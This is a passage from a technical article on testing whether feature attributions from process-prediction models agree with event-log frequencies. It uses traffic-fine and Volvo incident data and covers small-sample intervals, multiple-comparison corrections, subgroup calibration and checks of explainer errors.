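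Another drawback of the ratio is that it depends on how the analyst words the outcome. If 27.4% of fines with an appeal to a judge go to collection, compared with 45.5% of all fines, the ratio is 0.60. For avoiding collection, the shares are 72.6% and 54.5%, and the ratio is 1.33, which looks like a much weaker effect. The odds ratios, 0.45 and 2.2, are reciprocals, and the difference is 18 percentage points either way. Remaining time and cost have no odds, so the analyst would normally report the difference between the averages.

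### Three claims about traffic fines

Galanti and colleagues explained CatBoost's predictions of credit collection and compared three of the explanations with the log. The last three columns below compare their frequencies with a base rate of 45.5%, which is the share of cases with credit collection in the full log after excluding the 20,755 cases that appear unfinished.

| Latest activity | Attribution | Sent to collection | Share | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
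|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the prefecture registered | −0.85 | 282 of 4,043 | 7.0% | −38.5 points | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Appeal to a judge | −0.50 | 148 of 541 | 27.4% | −18.2 points | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Payment | +0.65 | 2,126 of 65,800 | 3.2% | −42.3 points | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The study treats all three claims as confirmed, but no base rate is consistent with all of them. An appeal to a judge lowers the chance of collection only if the base rate is above 27.4%, and a payment raises it only if the base rate is below 3.2%. Payments have the lowest frequency of the three and the only positive attribution.

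The study used 125,926 of the log's 150,370 cases, so its base rate may differ from 45.5%. But even if all 24,444 excluded cases had gone to collection, 34,553 collections would remain, giving a base rate of 27.44%, just above the 27.36% for appeals to a judge. Both claims about appeals therefore have the right direction, whichever cases the study left out.

They also hold if some appeals were unfinished. In the full log, 3,144 cases end with an appeal being sent to the prefecture and 134 with an appeal to a judge. Removing all of these from the study's counts would raise the two frequencies to 31% and 36%, still below the 47% base rate among cases that end in payment or collection.

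### Could the claim about payments still be right?

Galanti and colleagues called the positive attribution for payments surprising, and took the 3% as evidence that collection sometimes follows a payment. The 3% does show this, but the claim was that a payment *raises* the chance of collection, which the log, as counted, contradicts. However, the count may not describe the predictions the model made.

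The most promising explanation is that most payments end the case. In the full log, 67,201 cases end with a payment, after which there is nothing left to predict. If the software left out complete traces, the attribution describes only payments that were followed by another event, while the 65,800 cases also include payments that ended the case. The study's formal definitions include complete traces, so this explanation holds only if the software departed from them.

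Counting the cases with another event after a payment would test this. If all 2,126 collections came after the payment, their share of these cases would exceed the base rate of 45.5% as long as there were fewer than about 4,700 such cases. Drivers who paid in instalments could raise the count above 4,700, because a second payment is also another event.

The number of cases may be even smaller, judging by the attributions. If Galanti and colleagues rescaled probabilities with the formula 2p − 1, the attributions of −0.85 and −0.50 stand for probabilities of 7.5% and 25%, close to the observed 7.0% and 27.4%. The attribution for payments, +0.65, would stand for 82.5%, and the 2,126 collections would be 82.5% of about 2,600 cases. A count near 2,600 would therefore explain all three values. The two close matches could be a coincidence, since the same formula gives 85% for the bank's Bank Recess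 closures, while the frequency in the log is 71%.

Partial payment would explain why collection follows a payment, though Galanti and colleagues suspected poor coordination between the accounting department and the collection agency. According to *Time and Activity Sequence Prediction of Business Process Instances*, a fine goes to collection when the driver has not paid it in full. A driver who pays the original amount after it has doubled still owes money. *Interest-Driven Discovery of Local Process Models* found that drivers had already paid part of the fine in cases worth 110,000 of the 6.43 million euros sent to collection, or 1.7%. The 2,126 cases are 3.6% of all collections, and we would expect their share by value to be smaller if the drivers had already paid some of the debt.

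The timing of payments may also matter. A payment that does not end the case may often come late, after a penalty, when any fine with money still owing is close to collection. Cases with such payments would then have a high frequency of collection because of their stage, and the model might attribute some of that frequency to the payment.

Each explanation has its own count:

| Possible explanation | What to count | Result that would support it |
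|---|---|---|
| Most payments end the case | cases with a further event after a payment, and how many of them later went to collection | a share above the base rate |
| The driver paid only part | collections after a payment, separately for fines with money still owed and fines paid in full | almost no collections after full payment |
| The payment came late | collections among fines with a penalty, separately for those with and without a payment | a share no higher with a payment than without |

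The log contains the data needed for all of them. To find the amount still owed, the analyst takes the latest amount of the fine, adds the expenses for sending it and subtracts all payments so far. The order of events also matters, because a driver can pay after the fine has gone to collection, and such a case should not count as a collection that followed a payment.

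## Explanations that rest on few cases

The three claims about traffic fines each rest on at least 541 cases, but many attribute values in an event log are much rarer. The log of Volvo IT incidents, which Volvo supplied for a 2013 competition (van Dongen, Weber and colleagues, *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013*), is an extreme example. Vanden Broucke, Vanthienen and Baesens, in *Third International Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC'13)*, counted 704 products in its 7,554 incidents. Bautista, Akbar and colleagues, in *Process Mining in Information Technology Incident Management*, found that the 226 products with at least five incidents account for 6,724 of the 7,546 completed incidents. The other 478 products therefore share 822 incidents, an average of 1.7 each.

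A model can give a product its own attribution even if the product appears in only a few cases. Rare values tend to have both extreme frequencies in the log and extreme attributions, so the two often agree. When this agreement is measured on the cases the model learned from, it is very weak evidence that the explanation is right.

### Extreme frequencies by chance

With a support of three, a conditional frequency can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Suppose that 40% of incidents go to a second- or third-line support team and that the product makes no difference. The probability that all three incidents about a product go to one of these teams is then 0.4³, or 6.4%. Among 200 products with three incidents each, about 13 will show a frequency of 100% by chance, and about 43 will show 0%. An analyst who sorts the products by frequency will find those 13 at the top of the list. If each product had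 ten incidents, only about one in 50 such lists would contain a product at 100%.

The 40% is close to the real base rate. Van den Spiegel, Dieltjens and Blevi, in *BPI Challenge 2013*, found that first-line teams closed 60% of the completed incidents without help, and vanden Broucke and colleagues put the share at 63%. Many of Volvo's 478 rarest products have only one incident, which always gives a frequency of 0% or 100%. At a base rate of 40%, chance alone would make more than 100 of the 478 look as if they always needed a higher line.

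Average durations are also less reliable when they rest on few cases. The typical error of an average, called its standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. Incident durations have a standard deviation of 28.6 days, so an average over three incidents is typically off by 16.5 days, and an average over 300 by 1.7 days. A few very long waits can also distort an average. In the ranking of employees by vanden Broucke and colleagues, steps recorded under the name Anne Claire had the longest average duration, 103 days, but a median of only a few seconds.

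### How a model memorises a rare value

One-hot encoding gives a rare product its own column, which holds a 1 in very few training rows. Suppose there are three such rows, each from a different case, and all three cases went to a higher line. Gradient boosting can split on this column and put the three rows in a group of their own, called a leaf. The next tree then corrects the prediction for these rows alone.

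The software limits each correction to reduce overfitting. Suppose it uses a learning rate of 0.03 and shrinks the correction as if the leaf held three more rows with no error. For a model that minimises squared errors, each tree then removes 0.03 × 3/(3 + 3), or 1.5%, of the remaining error. After 200 trees with this split, 95% of the error is gone, and the prediction for the three rows has risen from 40% to 97%. Galanti and colleagues tried models with between 1,500 and 4,000 trees, so such limits may only delay memorisation.

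If the model uses only the product, the product's attribution is about +57 percentage points. The frequency in the training cases is 60 points above the base rate. If all three cases had stayed in the first line, the attribution would have been about −38 points, and the frequency would have been 40 points below the base rate. The attribution and the frequency agree whatever happened in the three cases, so their agreement cannot show whether the product matters.

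Held-out cases avoid this circularity, but a rare value may not appear in any of them. If an analyst holds out a third of the log at random, a product with three cases has a 30% chance of having none in the held-out set.

CatBoost normally treats an attribute with many values differently. It replaces each value with a smoothed frequency, which it calculates from the training rows:

(earlier rows with the value and the outcome + a × p) / (earlier rows with the value + a)

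Here p is a starting value, such as the base rate, and a is the number of imaginary rows it counts for. "Earlier" refers to a random order of the rows, and using only earlier rows keeps a row's outcome out of its own input. With p = 40% and a = 1, the three rows receive 40%, 70% and 80%. A new case with this product receives 85%, based on all three rows.

The trees use only this number, so they treat products with the same smoothed frequency alike. An attribution to one rare product therefore partly reflects what the model learned from other products with high frequencies. It depends less on three cases than the one-hot attribution does, but a count for that product alone is also a less direct test of it.

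The random order provides less protection in event logs because the rows are prefixes, and the earlier rows can include other prefixes of the same case, which often have the same outcome. Suppose the only training case with a product has ten prefixes, all followed by the outcome. The last prefix in the random order receives (9 + 0.4)/10, or 94%, and a new case with that product receives 95%. Counting the ten prefixes as one case would give the new case only 70%. An analyst can prevent this by calculating the smoothed frequencies from cases rather than prefixes before training.

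### How much a frequency can tell

The textbook confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails for extreme frequencies. For 3 of 3 it gives 100% plus or minus zero, as if three cases had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval works better. For a frequency p in n cases, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If all n cases had the outcome, the lower limit is simply n/(n + 3.84).

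| Count | Frequency | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 177 of 209 | 85% | 79% to 89% |

The last row shows the bank's closure reason with the fewest cases. Its frequency is lower than the first row's, but it is much better evidence of a high rate.

Even the Wilson interval is too optimistic for 3 of 3. Its lower limit of 44% excludes the base rate of 40%, even though a value that makes no difference has a 6.4% chance of producing 3 of 3 and a 95% interval should allow only 2.5% on each side. An analyst might therefore wrongly consider the claim confirmed. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact probabilities, starts at 29% and so includes the base rate. For 30 of 30 it starts at 88%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The exact interval is safer with fewer than about ten cases.

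Shrinkage moves each frequency towards the base rate, and moves it further when there are fewer cases. A common method starts from a Beta distribution, which describes how the underlying rates vary between values. Starting from Beta(4,6) is equivalent to adding ten imaginary cases, four of them with the outcome. This turns 3 of 3 into 7 of 13, or 54%, and 30 of 30 into 34 of 40, or 85%. CatBoost's formula gives the same results with p = 40% and a = 10.

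Shrinkage is useful for ranking because it puts 30 of 30 above 3 of 3. It cannot settle the direction of a claim, because the shrunken frequency always stays on the same side of the base rate as the original frequency. The shrunken frequency of 54% is still above the base rate of 40%, so an analyst who compared only these two numbers would accept the claim.

The result also depends on the number of imaginary cases. Beta(4,6) implies that 95% of products have rates between about 14% and 70%. Volvo's products seem to vary more than that, because all 75 incidents about product 542 involved a higher line, while the first line resolved all 158 incidents about product 566. With one imaginary case instead of ten, the estimate for 3 of 3 cases becomes 85%. An analyst can choose the number from how much the frequencies of common products vary.

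Bautista and colleagues also found that incidents are more likely to go to a higher line when they involve a product with few incidents. The frequency for a rare product should therefore shrink towards the rate for all rare products, which is probably above 40%.

### Correcting for many claims

When an analyst picks one claim out of 200, an interval calculated for that claim alone does not allow for the other 199 that could have been picked. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of claims, so an overall error rate of 5% leaves 0.025% for each of the 200. At a base rate of 40%, four escalated incidents out of four would occur by chance with a probability of 2.6%, which would be convincing for a single claim chosen in advance. With 200 claims, ten out of ten are needed. Applying the same correction to a Wilson interval reduces the lower limit for 3 of 3 from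 44% to 18%.

When analysts correct for the number of claims, they have to count those that the chart left out. If a dashboard shows the ten products with the largest attributions out of 704, the correction has to cover all 704, because the ten were chosen by comparing all of them.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false confirmation, which can be too strict for a long list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among those the analyst accepts. The analyst sorts the claims by probability, smallest first, and compares the probability at rank k with a limit of 5% × k/200. The analyst then accepts every claim up to the last one that passes. Suppose ten of the 200 products have 8 escalated incidents out of 8, which has a probability of 0.066% at the base rate. None of them passes Bonferroni's limit of 0.025%, but the Benjamini–Hochberg limit at rank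 ten is 0.25%, so all ten are accepted. The 13 products with 3 of 3 would fail under both methods.

### Many prefixes from one case

If three cases have ten prefixes each and all of them have the outcome, an analyst who counts rows gets 30 of 30. The lower limit rises from 44% to 89% without any new evidence. The effective sample size corrects for this. It is the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the rows:

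effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of rows, m is the number of prefixes per case, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prefixes from the same case. If all the prefixes of a case share one outcome, ρ is 1 and the 30 rows are equivalent to three independent observations. Remaining time changes during a case, so its ρ can be lower. If ρ is 0.5, the 30 rows are equivalent to about 5.5 independent observations.

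The effective sample size is even smaller when cases differ in length. Suppose one case supplies 28 of the 30 rows and two others supply one each. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is the square of the total row count divided by the sum of the squared row counts of each case, which is 900/786, or 1.1. Incidents in the Volvo log have between 1 and 123 events, with an average of 8.7. In the charts by Galanti and colleagues, the longest incident therefore counts as much as 14 average ones, and the bar for a rare value may mostly reflect one long case.

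Different cases can also be related. A single fault may lead dozens of users to report the same problem, and their incidents may all take the same route through the support lines. Counting each case separately would then overstate the evidence, just as counting prefixes does. Incidents about one product that began within a few hours of each other may share a cause, so the analyst can count them as one observation and check whether the result still holds.

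### Counts for the Volvo claims

The competition reports from 2013 cover the same log as the studies by Galanti and colleagues, so they supply some of the case counts missing from those studies.

The counts by Bautista and colleagues remove the doubt about the 2020 shares of incidents that went to a higher line, 18% in Poland and 79% in India. They cover 1,762 incidents from Poland and 490 from India, and give almost the same shares, 19% and 79%. The 95% intervals are about 17% to 21% for Poland and 75% to 82% for India, both far from the base rate of 40%, so both claims about these countries rest on enough cases.

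In the 2022 explanations of which incidents would go to a higher line, the leading products had values of about 0.80. Galanti and colleagues wrote that the products in the chart, such as product 691, were "always" associated with a higher line and never had the status "Wait - User". Both statements can easily be true of a product that has only one or two incidents.

None of the 2013 reports gives the number for product 691, but lists in two of them set an upper limit. Vanden Broucke and colleagues list the ten products with the most incidents that went to a higher line. Product 691 is not among them, and the last has 39, so product 691 has at most 39. Bautista and colleagues list the ten most common products that the first line never resolved alone. Product 691 is not on that list either, and the last product there has 17 incidents, which suggests that product 691 has 17 or fewer. The limit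 of 17 is less certain, because the matching list of products that the first line always resolved seems to omit product 328. Van den Spiegel and colleagues found 40 such incidents for that product, enough to put it near the top.

If there were 17 incidents, the Wilson interval would start at 82%, and the claim would be well supported on its own. If there were only one, the interval would start at 21%. Product 542 would have been a better example, since its 75 incidents put the lower limit at 95%. Steeman (2013) published the log as *BPI Challenge 2013, incidents*, so anyone can download it and count the incidents about product 691.

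The largest attribution for remaining time was +50 days, for incidents handled in the Netherlands. According to Galanti and colleagues, these took 197 days on average and the others 12.1. They also give 12.1 days as the average for all 7,554 incidents, so very few can be Dutch. If the two 12.1-day averages are correct to one decimal, they differ by at most 0.1 days. Dutch incidents took about 185 days longer than the rest on average, so they can make up at most 0.1/185, or 0.05%, of the total, which is four incidents.

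Four incidents could easily produce such an average. The longest incident in the log took about 771 days. If it were Dutch and the other three took less than a week each, the average would be 197 days. Probably only one or two of the four would be in the held-out third, so the 50-day bar would be based on just those.

Bautista and colleagues, however, counted 58 incidents from the Netherlands. Most likely, Galanti and colleagues compared the Dutch incidents with the average of all incidents and mislabelled it as the average of the others. If so, and if the 58 Dutch incidents averaged 197 days, the others would have averaged 10.7 days. The two papers may also have used different country columns. Paszkiewicz and Picard, in *Analysis of the Volvo IT Incident and Problem Handling Processes*, noticed that the log has two such columns, which are sometimes inconsistent.

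Even 58 Dutch incidents could be weak evidence. Together they would have lasted about 11,400 days, an eighth of the total for the whole log. The log ends on 23 May 2012, so an incident that began in 2012 could last less than five months, and Van den Spiegel and colleagues found only 62 that began earlier. For the Dutch incidents to average 197 days, some of them must have been among these 62. Almost all of the Dutch incidents concerned product 542, so a batch of related reports that stayed open for months would explain the average, and the 58 incidents might then amount to only a few independent observations.

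The direction of the claim is probably right. Vanden Broucke and colleagues measured how long incidents stayed with employees in each country and found an average of 12.5 days per step in the Netherlands, the third longest. They warn that a few long steps can raise such averages. Those steps may belong to the same incidents, so their finding is not fully independent confirmation.

**South Korea and Turkey.** South Korea has the larger attribution, although incidents in Turkey took about three days longer on average. Bautista and colleagues counted 65 incidents from South Korea and two from Turkey. The standard error, calculated from the standard deviation of the whole log, is about 3.5 days for South Korea and 20 for Turkey. The three-day difference is therefore too small to show which country should have the larger attribution.

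The log does not clearly confirm either direction. The South Korean average is four days above the overall average of 12.1, a gap only slightly larger than its standard error. A rough 95% interval for the South Korean average runs from 9 to 23 days. Turkey has two incidents, too few for a useful interval. Galanti and colleagues may have had more incidents for Turkey, because the team handling an incident can change, while Bautista and colleagues assigned each incident to one country of origin. Counting every incident that passed through Turkey would raise the average duration, because long incidents have more chances to involve any particular country.

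| Claim | Attribution | Figure from the log | Incidents counted in 2013 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 691 raises the chance of a higher line | 0.80 | "always" | at most 39, probably at most 17 | open until someone counts |
| The Netherlands raises remaining time | +50 days | 197 days | 58 | direction probably right, size unclear |
| South Korea raises remaining time | +8 days | 16 days | 65 | undecided |
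| Turkey raises remaining time | +6 days | 19 days | 2 | cannot be checked |

Another problem with the claims that three named employees raise the remaining time is that the log records only first names. Bautista and colleagues found 1,440 first names but 1,688 combinations of first name and country, so a count for "Luc" could combine several people, possibly none of whom caused the delay. Checks of these claims should count by name and country together, although this may still combine colleagues who share a first name in the same country.

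### Setting a minimum

A fixed minimum, such as 5 or 30 cases, is easy to apply but ignores the base rate. A better minimum is the smallest number of cases with which a perfect result would be convincing. With fewer cases, even a perfect result could not confirm the claim, so there is no point in counting. The table uses an error rate of 5%, and its last column applies the Bonferroni correction.

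| Base rate | Claim | Minimum for one claim | Minimum for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | value raises the chance | 4 | 10 |
| 40% | value lowers the chance | 6 | 17 |
| 10% | value raises the chance | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | value lowers the chance | 29 | 79 |

Claims that a value lowers the chance of a rare outcome need the most cases, because most cases would not have had that outcome anyway. Claims that a value raises the chance have very low minimums, and an analyst may want to require more cases, since a single recording error could decide the result. Real values seldom give perfect results, so all of these minimums are lower bounds. If the count uses only a held-out third of the log, a minimum of ten means about 30 cases in total.

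### Pooling rare values

Values below the minimum can sometimes be combined. A bank could group branches by region, and a help desk could group products by type. As with numeric ranges, the analyst must not choose the groups by looking at the outcomes of the cases to be counted. Bautista and colleagues wanted to group Volvo's products, but the log identifies them only by number.

An analyst can still test the explanations of rare values collectively. The analyst puts all rare products that raise the predicted chance of a higher line, according to the explanations, in one group and those that lower it in another, then compares how often held-out incidents in each group go to a higher line. Suppose the first group has 100 products with one held-out incident each, and 55 of these incidents go to a higher line. The interval is 45% to 64%. If only 35% of the incidents in the second group go to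 a higher line, the model has learned a real pattern across rare products. If the two frequencies are about the same, it has probably memorised chance outcomes in the training data. The second group is a better comparison than the base rate because incidents with rare products go to a higher line more often anyway. This test does not show which individual products have correct attributions.

### Showing the support

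If pooling is not possible, the result should be "cannot be checked", which is different from a disagreement. Suppose that 30 of 50 claims agree with the log, 5 disagree and 15 have too few cases. Of the 35 claims that could be checked, 86% agree, but those 35 are only 70% of all the claims. A reader needs both percentages. Leaving the other 15 out of the results would make the check look more complete than it was, especially if managers still see those claims on the dashboard.

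Each claim should also come with its support, given separately for training and held-out cases. The training count shows how much data the model had to learn from, and the held-out count limits how precise the check can be. An entry might read "12 of 14 held-out cases, 60% to 96%, base rate 40%; 31 training cases".

Some tools already show a kind of support. Nirdizati, a research platform for predictive process monitoring, includes the number of traces in some of its plots. IBM's dashboard uses darker bars for explanations that apply to more running cases. The bar for "Network Adjustment Requested" is long but light, which means a large average influence in few cases. The colour is a useful warning, but it covers only running cases, and a user also needs to know how many past cases the model learned from.

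Users also found the colours harder to read than numbers. In the test by Galanti and colleagues, 14 of the 20 participants (70%) correctly named the most frequent influence on cost, which was shown by the darkest bar. Five of the six who answered incorrectly had never used IBM's process-mining software. All 20 gave the right number when asked how many cases the closure type "Bank Recess" influenced.

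## Finding out why an explanation and the log disagree

If a claim has enough cases and the log still contradicts it, the explanation, the model or the count may be wrong, though sometimes all three are right. The analyst has to find the cause before deciding whether to retrain the model, replace the explanation software or count again.

### Six causes in order

The table starts with the causes that an analyst can check from the log alone.

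| Step | Possible cause | What to compute | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too few cases | interval for the held-out frequency | the interval includes the base rate |
| 2 | Wrong cases counted | the frequency again, from the same prefixes that the explanation covers | the disagreement disappears |
| 3 | Related attributes | frequencies within groups of cases at the same stage and with similar attributes | the disagreement disappears within the groups |
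| 4 | Model error | mean prediction for the held-out cases with the value | it lies outside the interval for the frequency |
| 5 | Explainer error | predictions after replacing the value and nothing else | they hardly move, or move against the attribution |
| 6 | Changed process | frequency and mean prediction for each period | they match in the older period but not in the newer one |

Recounting is also risky, because an analyst who tries enough definitions will usually find one that makes the log match the explanation. The results should therefore include the original count next to the corrected one, with the reason for the correction.

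### Three numbers for the same cases

Steps 3 to 5 are much easier with three numbers for the held-out cases that have the value: the observed frequency, the mean prediction and the average attribution. If the mean prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong about these cases. If the average attribution differs from the gap between the mean prediction and the baseline, the cause is either related attributes or an error in the explainer, the software that computes the attributions.

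Shapley attributions make this exact, because the attributions of all attributes add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Averaged over the cases with the value, this gives

attribution − (frequency − base rate) = (mean prediction − frequency) − (baseline − base rate) − (total attribution of the other attributes)

In the example of brokers and missing documents, the last term was +18 points, which is why the attribution could be −5 points even though the frequency was 13 points above the base rate.

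Suppose a bank trains a model on older loan applications to predict whether the customer will complain, and holds out the recent ones. Dana, an employee, joined the bank shortly before the split date. According to the explanation, handler = Dana raises the predicted chance of a complaint by 28 percentage points. The analyst finds 40 held-out cases that Dana worked on and examines each one as of the first event she handled.

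| For Dana's 40 held-out cases | Value | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 30% (12 of 40) | base rate: 25% | +5 points |
| Mean prediction | 55% | baseline: 25% | +30 points |
| Attribution to Dana | | | +28 points |

Forty cases are too few to establish that Dana's customers complain more often than others. Their complaint rate of 30% is above the base rate of 25%, so the claim would pass a check of the direction alone, but the Wilson interval for 12 of 40 runs from 18% to 45% and includes the base rate. The 40 cases are enough to show that the model's predictions for these customers are too high. At a mean prediction of 55%, about 22 of the 40 should have complained. If the predictions were right, the standard deviation of that number would be at most 3.1, and the actual 12 is more than three standard deviations below 22.

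The explanation, however, describes the model correctly. If the analyst replaces Dana in the 40 prefixes with handlers drawn at random from the log and changes nothing else, the mean prediction falls from 55% to 27%, so the model does add 28 points for Dana.

It learned to do so from only 12 training cases that Dana handled, and 9 of those customers complained. CatBoost's smoothing formula, with eight imaginary cases at the base rate, turns 9 of 12 into (9 + 2)/(12 + 8), or 55%. An analyst who counted the training cases would have found a complaint rate of 75% and confirmed the claim, and Dana might have been blamed for complaints that her later customers never made.

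All three numbers have to be computed over the same prefixes with the same weights. Comparing a mean prediction over prefixes with a frequency over cases can make the model look wrong when it isn't. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, describes the same problem in insurance. If longer policies also have higher claims per year, a premium based on the unweighted average over policies is too low to cover the claims, so the insurer has to weight each policy by its length.

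The R package in Mayer (2025), *Package {effectplots}*, calculates the average outcome and the average prediction for each value of an attribute, and accepts case weights. According to the documentation of its main function, *feature_effects*, the difference between the two averages shows the model's bias. The package also calculates partial dependence, the average prediction after setting the attribute to that value in every case. Partial dependence varies only that attribute, whereas the average prediction also includes the influence of correlated attributes, so a large gap between them is a sign that correlated attributes are involved.

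### Stratifying and matching

Counting cases separately within groups (strata), as in the broker example, shows whether related attributes account for a disagreement. The first split should usually be by stage of the case.

Dana first handled 28 of her 40 cases after the credit check and 12 before it. Among other employees' applications, 30% of those past the credit check and 20% of those before it led to a complaint. If Dana's cases had led to complaints at the same rates, we would expect 28 × 30% + 12 × 20%, or 10.8, complaints, but there were 12. So the stage accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points by which her frequency exceeds the base rate, and the remaining 3 points amount to about one complaint.

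Which attributes to stratify by depends on the purpose. For comparison with an interventional attribution, they should be the model's other inputs as they stood at the time of the prediction, not later events. If Dana often forgot to request a document and this caused complaints, stratifying by whether the finished case had all its documents would hide the effect of her work.

Stratifying by several attributes quickly leaves too few cases in each stratum. Four stages, three loan purposes and five ranges of loan amount make 60 strata, more than Dana has held-out cases. Many strata would contain none of her cases, and some would contain one of hers but nobody else's to compare it with. The analyst can merge strata, or train a second model without the handler as an input and group cases by its prediction, which combines the other attributes into a single score. Five groups of similar predicted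 risk may then replace the 60 strata, although the result depends on how good the second model is.

Matching avoids the need to sort cases into fixed groups. For each of Dana's cases, the analyst looks for another employee's case at the same stage, with the same purpose and a similar amount, without looking at how either case ended. Suppose this gives 40 pairs. Both customers complained in 3 pairs and neither did in 20. Only Dana's customer complained in 9, and only the other employee's customer did in 8. The 17 pairs with different endings provide the evidence, and they divide almost evenly. The analyst has to drop cases without a good match and should report how many were dropped, since the comparison doesn't cover them.

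Sometimes an explanation can't be compared with the log. *Exploring Interpretability for Predictive Process Analytics* (Sindhgatta, Ouyang and Moreira, 2019), an early study of process predictions, shows this. It examined accurate models from two benchmarks, including the one by Teinemaa and colleagues. The models used XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, on public logs from a hospital, a lender and a municipality in the Netherlands. The researchers ranked attributes by XGBoost's own importance scores, explained single predictions with LIME, and looked up the highlighted attributes in the logs.

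For the loans, one model covered prefixes of all lengths. Its six most important attributes were counts of activities such as cancelling or approving an application, none of which occurs before the 14th event. For a case with only five events, LIME still listed the absence of a cancellation as a reason to expect that the customer would get the loan. Case frequencies over all prefixes would probably support this claim, because a cancelled application rarely ends in a loan. But no prefix with five events contains a cancellation, so the frequency at that length equals the base rate and there are no cancelled cases to compare with.

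Sindhgatta and colleagues concluded that a single model was unsuitable for short prefixes, even though it was more accurate overall than separate models for each prefix length. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the explanation is uninformative for short prefixes, because an attribute that is the same in all of them, such as the absence of a cancellation, cannot help to tell them apart. The prediction was still correct and may have drawn on other attributes too. In a later paper, *Explainable AI Enabled Inspection of Business Process Prediction Models*, Ouyang, Sindhgatta and Moreira (2021) note that the same absence can be relevant after 25 events, when a cancellation could already have happened.

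### Model error and subgroup calibration

Comparing the mean prediction with the frequency is a test of calibration. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other prediction. Such a model can still be wrong about a particular attribute value. Suppose that two employees handle equal numbers of cases, that 20% of one's customers and 60% of the other's complain, and that the model predicts 40% for everyone. Overall, 40% of the cases lead to a complaint, as predicted, but the prediction is too high for the first employee and too low for the second. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) calls the usual property auto-calibration and distinguishes it from the stronger requirement that the prediction be right for every combination of attributes.

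Multicalibration lies between these two and requires calibration within each of a chosen set of subgroups. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the average prediction then equals the average outcome in every subgroup. If the subgroups are "handler = Dana", "closure type = Inheritance" and so on, the mean-prediction test checks this equality.

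*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) works through such tests on 82,017 claims for injuries at work, a quarter of them held out. The simplest model predicts the same cost for every claim, the training average of 13,001. On the held-out claims, it is too low by only 24 on average, but this is the sum of −934 from women's claims and +910 from men's. A gradient boosting model reduces these contributions to −191 and +286. Each contribution is the total error for one sex divided by the number of *all* claims, so it understates the error per claim in that group. To check a claim about a value's influence, the analyst should instead divide by the number of cases with that value.

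The boosting model's remaining errors may be due to chance. Its overall error of 96 has a p-value of 0.79, which implies a standard error of about 360. A few very expensive injuries dominate such averages, just as a few very long cases dominate average durations in an event log.

Some models pass this test automatically on their training cases. With a one-hot column for each category, a Poisson regression or a logistic regression without a penalty exactly reproduces each category's average outcome. In the injury data, the Poisson model's errors for women and men were zero on the training claims but 105 and 20 on the held-out claims. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* recommends using training data to find omitted attributes and test data to judge the model.

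It also warns that testing more subgroups increases the estimation error, and that a model can pass every chosen test and still be wrong elsewhere. Training a model to be right about many subgroups also takes many cases. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves how many are needed when a model has to predict several related properties of an outcome. If the properties are an average and a variance, halving the permitted error takes roughly 16 times as many cases. A bank with hundreds of handlers therefore cannot expect its model to be well calibrated for each of them, and has more reason to test calibration for the handlers that appear in explanations.

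### Explainer error

If the model fits the log and related attributes do not account for the attribution, the explainer may have computed it incorrectly. Three quick checks can test for this. The attributions of one case should add up to its prediction minus the baseline. Running the explainer again on the same model should give nearly the same numbers. Replacing the attribute value, as with Dana, should move the predictions in the direction of the attribution.

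An explainer can be right even when its explanation fails a replacement test. Yaacov and colleagues describe a patient with a head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would have been fatal. If a model predicts death from either injury alone, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, although a Shapley attribution would correctly divide the credit between them. In such cases, the analyst should replace both values together.

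Repeated runs mainly expose errors from random sampling. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) found SHAP almost perfectly stable on process data, while LIME's results varied between runs to a degree that depended on the number of columns in the encoding. LIME samples its altered copies at random, which probably explains the variation. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a program with a sign error would give the same wrong answer every time.

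Explanations can also change between runs because the model has changed. Elkhawaga, Abuelkheir and Reichert (2022), in *Explainability of Predictive Process Monitoring Results*, tested how preparing the data affects explanations. They used logs of sepsis patients, traffic fines, loans and hospital bills, with nine outcomes. They encoded prefixes either as counts, with one model for all lengths, or event by event, with a model for each length. On each version they trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model. They ranked the attributes by the models' own importance scores, by SHAP and by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling an attribute's values increases a model's error. They ran everything twice and compared the rankings with correlations and other statistics from the logs.

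With counts, XGBoost's most important attributes differed between the two runs on every log except, in part, the sepsis logs. SHAP kept the same attributes for XGBoost but often changed their order, while its results for logistic regression were identical. Elkhawaga and colleagues blame strong correlations between attributes. Every log, for example, contained both the hour of an event and the time since midnight, which are almost the same information. If each run trained a new XGBoost model, one model may have used the hour and the other the time since midnight, and both explanations could be correct.

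They also found that the logistic regression's most important attributes hardly overlapped with those most strongly associated with the outcome. The journal version of *Explainability of Predictive Process Monitoring Results* concludes that the correlations and the large number of columns mostly kept both models from relying on attributes related to the outcome. That is possible, but their statistic measures each attribute's association with the outcome separately, and a good model can rely on attributes that matter only in combination, like the bank's two automatic checks. Comparing mean predictions with frequencies would have shown whether the models were wrong.

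### A process that has changed

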